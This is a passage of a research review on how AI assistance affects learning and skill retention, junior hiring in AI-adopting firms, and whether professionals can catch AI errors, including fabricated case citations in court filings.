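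Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why results got worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. The improvement suggests that students used AI during unsupervised tests. The decline could come from AI use while studying, or from something else that affects word problems in particular, such as weaker reading. The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and the figures for study time and test results come from different sets of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

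### Competitive programmers

A study of competitive programmers found losses in one group and possible gains in another. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao had no record of who used AI and inferred it from how users practised. People who paste in AI-written solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and less often make quick corrections after a failure.

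Most users in the analysis had never been on the roster of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among these users, those whose style was markedly more AI-like (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, a modest difference given that the average gain over the period was 300 points. Yao found no clear relationship among the elite contestants. Among collegiate finalists who had started competing since mid-2021, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI-like style were on teams that did slightly better in the finals, where contestants work under supervision without AI.

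Yao proposes that people can use AI in place of practice or alongside it, and that practice records don't distinguish between the two. Qualifying rounds, where AI isn't used, then eliminate most of those who used it in place of practice. This would explain all three results, but the evidence is weak. The result for recent finalists is based on only 67 people, and elite contestants also showed a loss when the inclusion rules were looser.

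The measure of AI use is also doubtful. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and the difference between newer and older users was greatest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped less than on easy ones. Yao acknowledges that a gradual change in how people practise, unrelated to AI, could also explain these facts.

### From one session to a career

An hour with a new library is a tiny part of a programmer's training. A programmer who joins a project that uses Trio will meet the same kinds of error again the following week, and may then learn what they didn't in the first hour. Or they may hand those errors to the AI too, and do the same with the next library, so that the gaps in their knowledge accumulate. Experiments that last one session can't show which of these happens. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise cautions that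 results from brief trials do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Conditions at work could make the effect larger or smaller. People who will have to maintain their code have more reason to understand it than participants who will never see Trio again, but many employees are also told to work quickly. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to think about what to ask, and some reread the instructions and rewrote their questions. AI agents can now carry out a whole task from a brief request, and the researchers expect people to learn even less when using them.

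The longer experiments give little support to fears of a general mental decline. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), participants did eight sessions of puzzles, reading and other exercises over four weeks, some with ChatGPT and some without. Their results on parts of a standard intelligence test showed no sign of cognitive change. But a few hours of puzzles are unlikely to change general intelligence, and a programmer can fail to learn Trio without becoming less intelligent.

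At least one trial has tested professionals without an LLM after they had worked with one for months. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) and Yao both describe this trial, in which Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers an AI for three months. Those lawyers drafted better while they had it, and junior lawyers improved most. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether experienced professionals lose skill by working with an LLM, and over three months they apparently did not.

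The junior lawyers showed no average gain on the unaided task. Compared with juniors who had worked without AI, more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

### Does someone who always has an AI need the skill?

Shen and Tamkin's quiz had programmers work without AI, which few will have to do. When an AI is always at hand, a low unaided score matters mainly if the missing knowledge also makes someone worse at working with the AI. Neither Shen and Tamkin nor Liu and colleagues tested whether it does. They could have given both groups the assistant for a second, harder task and checked whether those who had learned without it did better.

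Some evidence suggests that they do. SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* describes an experiment in which employees with different backgrounds wrote articles with AI. Marketing staff did almost as well as web analysts, but technology specialists, who had no training in writing such content, lagged behind both by 13%. All three groups used the AI about equally well to organise ideas. People's own skills still mattered when everyone had the same AI, though better models may narrow the gap and the result may not apply to programming.

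Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind the library. They left out questions that required writing code, because an AI query or a web search can easily correct mistakes in syntax. The loss they measured was in the skills that are hardest to dismiss as obsolete, because people need them to supervise an AI's work.

Some skills also matter because other skills depend on them. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a student who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. In professional work, nobody knows for certain which skills are of this kind. A programmer can probably do without memorising Trio's function names, but understanding why simultaneous tasks can interfere with each other is more likely to be useful with the next library, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

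Yao also argues that people at the top of a field work on problems at the edge of what AI can do, where it makes more mistakes and only an expert can notice them. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI already depends on such people more than it seems to, because today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. If that is right, the harm from learning less now will become visible only when those experts retire. Both arguments assume that AI will still do some important work badly when today's beginners become experts, which is harder to predict the longer the training takes.

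## Can AI help be arranged so that people keep learning?

People who asked an AI for explanations or hints tended to do better on their own afterwards than people who asked for answers. But they chose how to use the AI, so asking for hints may not be why they did better. If it is, a company or a teacher could build an assistant that gives only hints.

Fan distinguishes the help a system is designed to give from the thinking the user does. The type of help doesn't determine how much the user thinks. A pupil can click through five hints without thinking and get the solution from the last one, while a careful programmer can learn a lot by checking a finished answer line by line. In three of the studies Fan reviewed, researchers randomly assigned the type of help but could only observe the thinking. When a tutor that gives hints gets better results than one that gives answers, the trial shows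 that the tutor works in that setting, but not that extra thinking was the reason, because the hints might also have been clearer or more accurate.

### Hints instead of answers

The best-known of these trials took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared practising without AI, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and with a version of the same model that gave hints but held back the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

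| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided chatbot | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

These changes are relative, so if pupils who practised without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% drop would lower the average to about 50. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse without it.

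The guided version largely removed the harm but did not improve test results. Its users solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils without AI, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the two groups did equally well on the test. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both chatbots a great success.

The guided chatbot also used hints that teachers had designed, so the trial can't separate the benefit of those hints from the benefit of holding back answers. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes in school maths. That would help pupils who read its explanations but also make copying from it more rewarding.

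### Learning more with AI than without it

Even a plain chatbot can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI, and roughly 70% of those did, nearly all with an ordinary ChatGPT account. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

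Cheating may account for part of the first gap. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gap to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, proctors saw nobody break the rules and no student admitted to it, so the later result doesn't have this problem.

Both groups spent almost the same time on the task. In Barcaui's trial, ChatGPT users prepared for little more than half as long as the others, which may explain why the results differ. The Middlebury students with AI access spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes caution that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, and they don't conclude that wider use would raise learning overall.

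How students used the AI seems to have mattered. According to the chat logs, 61% of those who used it only worked alongside it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% only had it do the work and 27% did both. A week later, the first group scored 0.24 standard deviations above students without AI access, and those who only delegated scored 0.24 below them. But only about six students purely delegated, and they chose to do so, so delegating may not be what lowered their scores.

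In another experiment, the AI commented on people's work without doing it for them. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people had three short conversations in which they tried to comfort an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some participants received an AI coach's comments on what they had written, some watched short videos by a human coach, some had both, and some had neither. Compared with people who had neither, participants improved by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the AI coach, and 1.26 with both.

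Only 2.9% of the people who practiced without either kind of coaching clearly improved, compared with 21.6% of those with the AI coach. One reason may be that people couldn't see what they were doing wrong. After their conversations, 87% believed they had shown understanding well, but an AI rater agreed in only 9% of cases. Full phrases recommended by the coach appeared in just 1.3% of the AI-coach group's later conversations, so participants were not simply repeating its words.

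These gains may be overstated, because an AI did the scoring and it scored the same behaviours the coach had taught, although human judges tended to prefer the conversations it rated highly. The experiment lasted a single session and every conversation was with a machine, so it can't show whether participants were any better at comforting a friend a month later.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. This fits the results for senior patent lawyers, who also did better without an AI after months of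 working with one. But the study covered one firm, and an outage is a less reliable test of skill than a planned trial.

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised studies and found that AI raised unaided results by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects a student. Fan also cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with good results are more likely to be published.

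### What the successful designs share

The people who gained from AI mostly still did what they would later have to do alone. Kumar's participants wrote every message themselves. The customer-support agents had to run the conversation and deal with the customer's reaction. Most of the Middlebury students who used AI asked it to explain the subject, and they all knew that a test would follow. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot, by contrast, could finish their practice without solving a problem themselves, though they would have to do so in the exam.

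The AI also gave people something they lacked, whether an explanation, criticism or a good example. The customer-support assistant suggested complete replies, which is evidence against the view that an assistant should never give the answer. Tsipursky proposes that the agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer responded and then handle the next case. A pupil who copies a solution does none of these things. Nobody has randomised these features separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

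Experiments that steer people towards doing more of the work give it some support. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI but researchers varied how learners used it. In four, including the Turkish trial, the steered group did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The smallest gain came from requiring pupils to take notes. In one of the two exceptions, students given written guidance pasted fewer questions into the AI but did not get higher exam scores.

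### Attempts, reflection and delays

An assistant can ask users to attempt a task and judge their own attempt before it offers criticism. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) tested this with 1,176 first-year science students at four universities, who drafted and revised three scientific arguments over ten weeks. The study randomly assigned whole class sections to one of four kinds of feedback, and the AI (GPT-5) could criticise a draft but not rewrite it. In week 10, everyone wrote a new argument under supervision without AI. Markers scored the work from 4 to 16.

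| Feedback on each draft | Average improvement after revision | Score on the later task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| From two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| From the AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Own assessment, then the AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Own assessment, then classmates, then the AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Direct AI feedback improved the drafts more than classmates' feedback did, but it left students no better at the later task. Students who had to assess their own draft before seeing the AI's comments did better on both measures. On the later task, they were 0.39 standard deviations ahead of those who went straight to the AI. Their advantage may come partly from extra time and effort, which Ates could not separate from the effect of judging their own work first. The extra time is also the main drawback of this design.

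Prompts that only ask people to reflect seem to work less well for beginners. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) followed 329 students in an introductory design and programming course for a semester. The students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and received one of three kinds of AI feedback. Directive feedback told them what to change, for example by suggesting a more believable wrong option. Reflective feedback asked questions, such as whether one option stood out. The third kind combined the two. Students revised 21.1% of their drafts after directive feedback, 12.1% after reflective feedback and 27.5% after the combination.

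A beginner who doesn't know what makes a wrong option believable may struggle to use a question about it. But Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that the low revision rate may also reflect some students thinking about the questions and deciding to keep their drafts. The finished work was about equally good in all three groups, possibly because most drafts were good to begin with. The trial didn't test students without AI, so it shows which feedback they acted on but not which taught them most.

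Ates's students also had to reflect, but the AI then gave them specific criticism to compare with their own judgement. That may be why reflection appeared more useful there, though the two trials measured different things. In a large biology course, students taking practice exams had to explain each answer and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's feedback. Students said they carried these habits into their real exams, according to *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), but self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of exam results.

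Designers can also delay the AI's answer or make users commit to their own first. Researchers have mainly tested such measures as a way to reduce overreliance, and de Jong notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that most of the evidence comes from single sessions. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least. Experts who can already judge the AI's advice may find the delay tedious. People can also learn to dismiss repeated prompts, as they do software warnings. De Jong also raises the possibility that professionals will come to reflect only when the tool tells them to.

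Hints, however, can leave a learner stuck. A good human tutor notices this and gives more help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of whether a guided AI tutor adapts its help when a student remains stuck. Hints may no longer be expensive to write. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people that found no statistically significant difference in learning gains between maths help written by ChatGPT and help written by humans.

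Schools can have a person check the AI's messages, though this takes that person's time. In a trial in UK classrooms, tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and approved the vast majority of its messages without edits. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports immediate benefits but says that measuring lasting ones would require following students for several months.

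### Learning modes

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer learning modes, which guide users with questions and hints instead of going straight to the answer. Fan looked for published studies of what people learn with these modes and found none through mid-2026. So the companies released the modes, and schools could adopt them, before anyone had published a test of whether they achieve their main purpose.

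The Turkish trial gives some reason for optimism, since its guided chatbot was an ordinary model with extra instructions, which any company could write. But the chatbot had teachers' hints for the lesson topics, whereas a general learning mode has to identify a student's mistakes without them. Fan cites a comparison in which language models only marginally reproduced the way established tutoring software adapts to a student. The model that followed instructions best also tended to give overly direct feedback.

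Learning modes may also reach fewer of the students who need support. Fan notes that when such tools were openly available, students who already had good support were more likely to use them.

### Do people choose the slower help?

Many people take the answer when it is readily available. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. At Middlebury, most AI users asked for explanations instead. Incentives may explain much of the difference. Liu's participants earned the same amount however well they did, while the Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on tests they had to take without AI.

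*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of college students in science and technology in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The real share of shortcuts could be higher, because people under-report them. At Middlebury, 29% of the students with AI access had it draft text, according to the logs, but only 17% said so afterwards.

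Students may also pick the easier help because they misjudge what it does for them. Contractor and Reyes asked the students without AI access how much it would have raised their scores on the later test. These students predicted about 25 percentage points, but the actual gain was about four. Students who had been allowed to use AI predicted three. But experience doesn't always correct such beliefs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Turkish pupils who practised with AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

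Students may rarely use AI help that they have to seek out. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared several ways of offering AI feedback on students' drafts. When students had to open the assistant themselves, they ignored it for 99% of drafts. When the platform showed the feedback automatically and asked them to select suggestions to act on, they selected some for 63% of drafts and made many more revisions, though this doesn't necessarily mean they learned more.

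A university can build such steps into its own platform, but it can't easily stop a student from opening an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Companies that sell AI tools face the same problem with their customers. De Jong points out that if a rival tool gives the same help without the extra steps, organisations will feel pressure to switch to it, even if the slower tool would have kept their staff more skilled.

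## Are employers still training new experts?

Professionals learn much of what they need to know after they finish studying, in a first job where someone more experienced corrects their work. A well-designed AI assistant could help new professionals learn more from that job, but only if employers hire them.

### How routine work pays for training

Beginners in law, accounting, banking and programming have traditionally started with routine tasks, such as reviewing contracts, checking figures or fixing small errors in code. Senior colleagues correct their work, and the beginners gradually pick up judgement that nobody has written down.

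A senior's time is expensive, and a firm that spends it on training may never benefit. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers get around this by earning money from trainees' work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, describes this arrangement as a subsidy that AI has cut.

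Suppose a firm is deciding whether to employ a junior for a year, and an AI can now do the routine part of the work for $10,000.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's routine work | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of the junior's harder work | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Salary | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Senior's time spent on corrections | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Gain or loss to the firm | +$20,000 | −$120,000 |

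The junior is as capable as before, but the firm will no longer pay $150,000 for work it can buy for $10,000.

Five years of such losses would cost the firm $600,000 and might produce a senior whose work is worth $500,000 a year for decades. That would be a good investment for the economy but a poor one for the firm, because rivals that trained nobody can offer the new senior nearly the full $500,000, and the firm has to match them or lose the senior. Every firm therefore does better by hiring seniors trained elsewhere, but if they all try this, there will be few seniors to hire. A shortage would raise seniors' pay, but the firms that trained them would get little of the increase.

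Real firms are somewhat better off, because employees don't leave for every higher offer. The junior also stands to gain a lot from the training and could pay for it by accepting a lower salary, but in this example the firm would break even only if the junior worked for free.

### A model of who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds a formal model around this limit on what juniors can pay. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and their skill is tacit, so a novice can acquire it only by working beside them. A novice who works for an expert in one period has exactly that expert's level of skill in the next.

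Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and do them better than novices, so the expert hires novices for the remaining N − I. The expert's output is q × m^I × h^(N−I), where q is the expert's skill, m is the productivity of machines and h is that of novices. There are as many novices as experts and each expert needs several, so only the more skilled experts end up with any. In an economy with 100 of each and six tasks per project, more automation would have the following effect:

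| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by machines (I) | 2 | 4 |
| Novices per expert (N − I) | 4 | 2 |
| Experts who employ novices | Best 25 | Best 50 |
| Novices with jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Novices who learn from the best 25 experts | 100 | 50 |

Output rises at first because machines do more of the work and 25 more experts can run projects. But half the novices now learn from less skilled experts and later pass on that lower skill. The best methods spread more slowly, so growth can fall even though every novice still has a job. Ide shows that the later losses can outweigh the early gains.

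The best experts train too few novices because nobody can pay them to train more. Novices compete so hard to train under them that the wage falls to zero, which Ide compares to the low effective pay of junior bankers who work 100 hours a week. Novices would even borrow to pay for training, but tacit skill makes poor collateral because a lender can't verify or repossess it. A top expert therefore chooses between a machine and a free novice, and if the expert is skilled enough, the machine's higher productivity makes it the better choice. The expert has no reason to consider the income the novice would have earned later.

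Several changes could reverse the result. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay to keep the most valuable training places open. New tasks that only people can do would lead top experts to hire more novices. AI could also save experts so much supervision time that they run more projects. In the example above, the best 25 experts would train more people than before if each ran three projects with two novices per project. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like lost training places than experts running more projects.

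The model's main weakness is its assumption that machines never learn to do the expert's own part of the work. If they did, a shortage of human experts would do less damage to output. In Garicano and Rayo's model (*Training in the Age of AI*, 2025), apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as before AI if a graduate working with AI produces more than e times (about 2.7 times) what the AI produces alone. If an AI's work is worth $100,000 a year, the graduate's would have to be worth about $272,000. Below that threshold, masters have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that training is safest in professions where experts add a lot to what AI can do.

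### Evidence on junior hiring

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used LinkedIn résumés to track employment at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. It counted a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up less than 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

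Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at adopters and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar result when they compared juniors with seniors within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

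The firms mainly hired fewer juniors and did not dismiss more, so the number of people starting a career probably fell by more than 9%. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and normally replaces 30 a year, or 45 over six quarters. To end up with nine fewer juniors, it would have to hire only 36, a cut of 20%.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers to compare employment in occupations that differ in how many of their tasks AI could do. Their August 2026 update found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. For this age group, employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate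 as in the less exposed ones. The researchers' summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that this gap was 15% a year earlier and that there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers seem to want more of the skill that people learn on the job, while giving fewer people the chance to learn it.

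A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US has the largest numbers but the weakest link to AI. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The shortfall includes workers of all ages, so it is not a count of missing trainees. The share of job advertisements for entry-level positions is more relevant. In the year to June 2026, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, so it is not disinterested.

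### Interest rates, overhiring and offshoring

Other changes in the same years could also have reduced junior hiring. The strongest rival explanation is that borrowing became more expensive. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think the timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

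Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accept this. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they report that after controlling for overall changes in each firm's employment, the decline among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute at least part of the earlier fall to other causes. But they also find that exposed occupations are less sensitive to interest rates on average, and that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation and found no sign that juniors at adopting firms respond differently to unexpected changes in interest rates.

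Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. That can't fully explain the gap for young workers, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in occupations exposed to AI had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and they have since fallen below it. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) still counts the correction in tech hiring as part of the explanation, even though newer research strengthens the case for AI.

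There is less evidence on offshoring. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations suited to remote work and outsourcing did not account for their results. But a firm that adopts AI might also move junior work abroad, and neither study seems to measure that directly.

Remote work may have reduced training even without AI. McKinsey Quarterly cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, because novices are harder to train at a distance. Ide describes a study of a Fortune 500 firm in which younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they control for remote work, so both causes may be operating.

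AI probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring, and more of it since 2024 than before, but the size of its share is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures descriptive, not causal. The gaps they report shrink when they account for education, are larger than those in national surveys, and depend on how they control for changes within firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a decline that began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later, in which case hiring could recover if those expectations prove wrong.

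### Do the remaining juniors learn faster?

A junior who no longer spends months reviewing standard contracts could start negotiating them sooner, and a firm might then train as many experts as before from fewer hires. Some employers seem to expect more from beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports that entry-level roles increasingly call for more senior work, which makes them harder for young people to get.

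A job can look more senior without gaining any new tasks. If an advertisement lists eight routine tasks and two difficult ones, and AI takes over four of the routine ones, the difficult ones rise from 20% to 33% of the total. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for senior tasks moving into junior jobs at firms that had adopted AI and found no measurable shift.

They did find a small rise in the rate at which these firms promoted juniors. This could mean that juniors were learning faster, but it could also mean that firms needed as many new seniors as before and had fewer juniors to promote. A firm that promotes ten of its 100 juniors each year has a promotion rate of 10%. If it has only 91 juniors and still promotes ten, the rate rises to 11%.

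Direct evidence on what juniors learn is mixed. The customer-support agents described above kept some of their improvement when their AI went down, but the junior patent lawyers showed no average gain in unaided work after three months of using AI. Both groups already had jobs, so these results can't show what happens to people who would have been hired a few years ago but wouldn't be today.

Many of those people will find other work, but they may learn less from it. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop gains little experience that would help them become a senior programmer.

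Young people can also adapt by choosing a different first job. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) used résumé data to estimate how skills from one occupation carry over to others. In the resulting model, automation affects relative wages less because people change which jobs they start in, but automating one occupation can also lead to more automation further up the career ladder. The model covers only whole occupations, so it can't show whether a beginner gets a good mentor.

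The hiring studies don't track the juniors that AI-adopting firms would once have hired. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Any survey would count these graduates as employed, but if the best mentors work elsewhere, their move to these firms is the kind of loss Ide's model predicts.

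## Can professionals still check the answers they are given?

As employers hire fewer juniors and give more routine work to AI, the remaining professionals spend more time reviewing its output. How well they check it determines how many of its mistakes reach a patient, a client or a court.

### What a check requires

Suppose a chat assistant recommends 500 mg of a drug twice a day for a patient with weak kidneys, and the right dose is half that. To catch the mistake, the physician first has to suspect that the dose is wrong, perhaps because it looks high for this patient. They then have to know to check the kidney section of the prescribing information, and have a few minutes to do it before the next patient arrives.

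Errors become harder to notice if better models mainly stop making the obvious ones. A dose ten times too high would alarm any physician, but a doubled dose may not, especially if the physician no longer works out doses and has lost the sense of what is normal. People learn where to look by using the sources, and someone who always asks the assistant gets little of that practice. Citations can help, but the dermatology experiment with CORA suggested that they can also reassure people who should have read more closely.

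Even a reviewer who could spot every error may not have time to check every answer. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours. If the reviewer catches 30 mistakes, that averages about five and a half hours of checking per mistake. If the model improves and the reviewer catches only six, the average rises to about 28 hours. A manager who sees those figures will be tempted to cut the time for review.

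### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

Workers report similar obstacles. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of real tasks. They said whether they had thought critically about each task, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether the AI had made the thinking easier or harder.

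Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples (59%). They were less likely to do so when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own. Often, those who didn't check had not realised they should, lacked time, or did not see checking as part of their job. Others could not improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject.

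Participants' descriptions also suggest that their work had moved from doing tasks to overseeing them. They spent less effort finding information and writing drafts, and more verifying the AI's output and fitting it to their needs. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing an answer with outside sources, but only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited.

These findings are all self-reported, so they miss any wrong answers that people accepted without noticing. The researchers did not check whether the AI's answers were right. The link between trusting the AI and thinking less about its answers may also be partly harmless, since it may be sensible for someone who trusts a chatbot to shorten an email to think less about the result. About 72% of the participants were under 35, so the results may not apply to senior professionals.

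### Invented cases in court

The best record of failed checking comes from the courts, where opponents and judges read what lawyers file. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings involving material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that don't exist. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. On 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

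With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Its total therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. A separate list by a barrister, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). But lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

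*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free website where anyone can paste in a citation to see whether the case exists. Some well-documented cases suggest several reasons why lawyers skip this check.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT for confirmation and submitted text it had written as copies of the decisions. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

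A person may also rely on an AI answer without meaning to use AI. In April 2026, an English prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the decision's written record cited a nonexistent judgment three times. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the error was discovered only in October, when the boy's lawyers received the record. The judges found that the error had not affected the outcome.

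The prosecution service said it already required a person to check AI results, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026), a report in a Ukrainian legal newspaper. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the service's lawyers had cited a fictitious case to the same court before.

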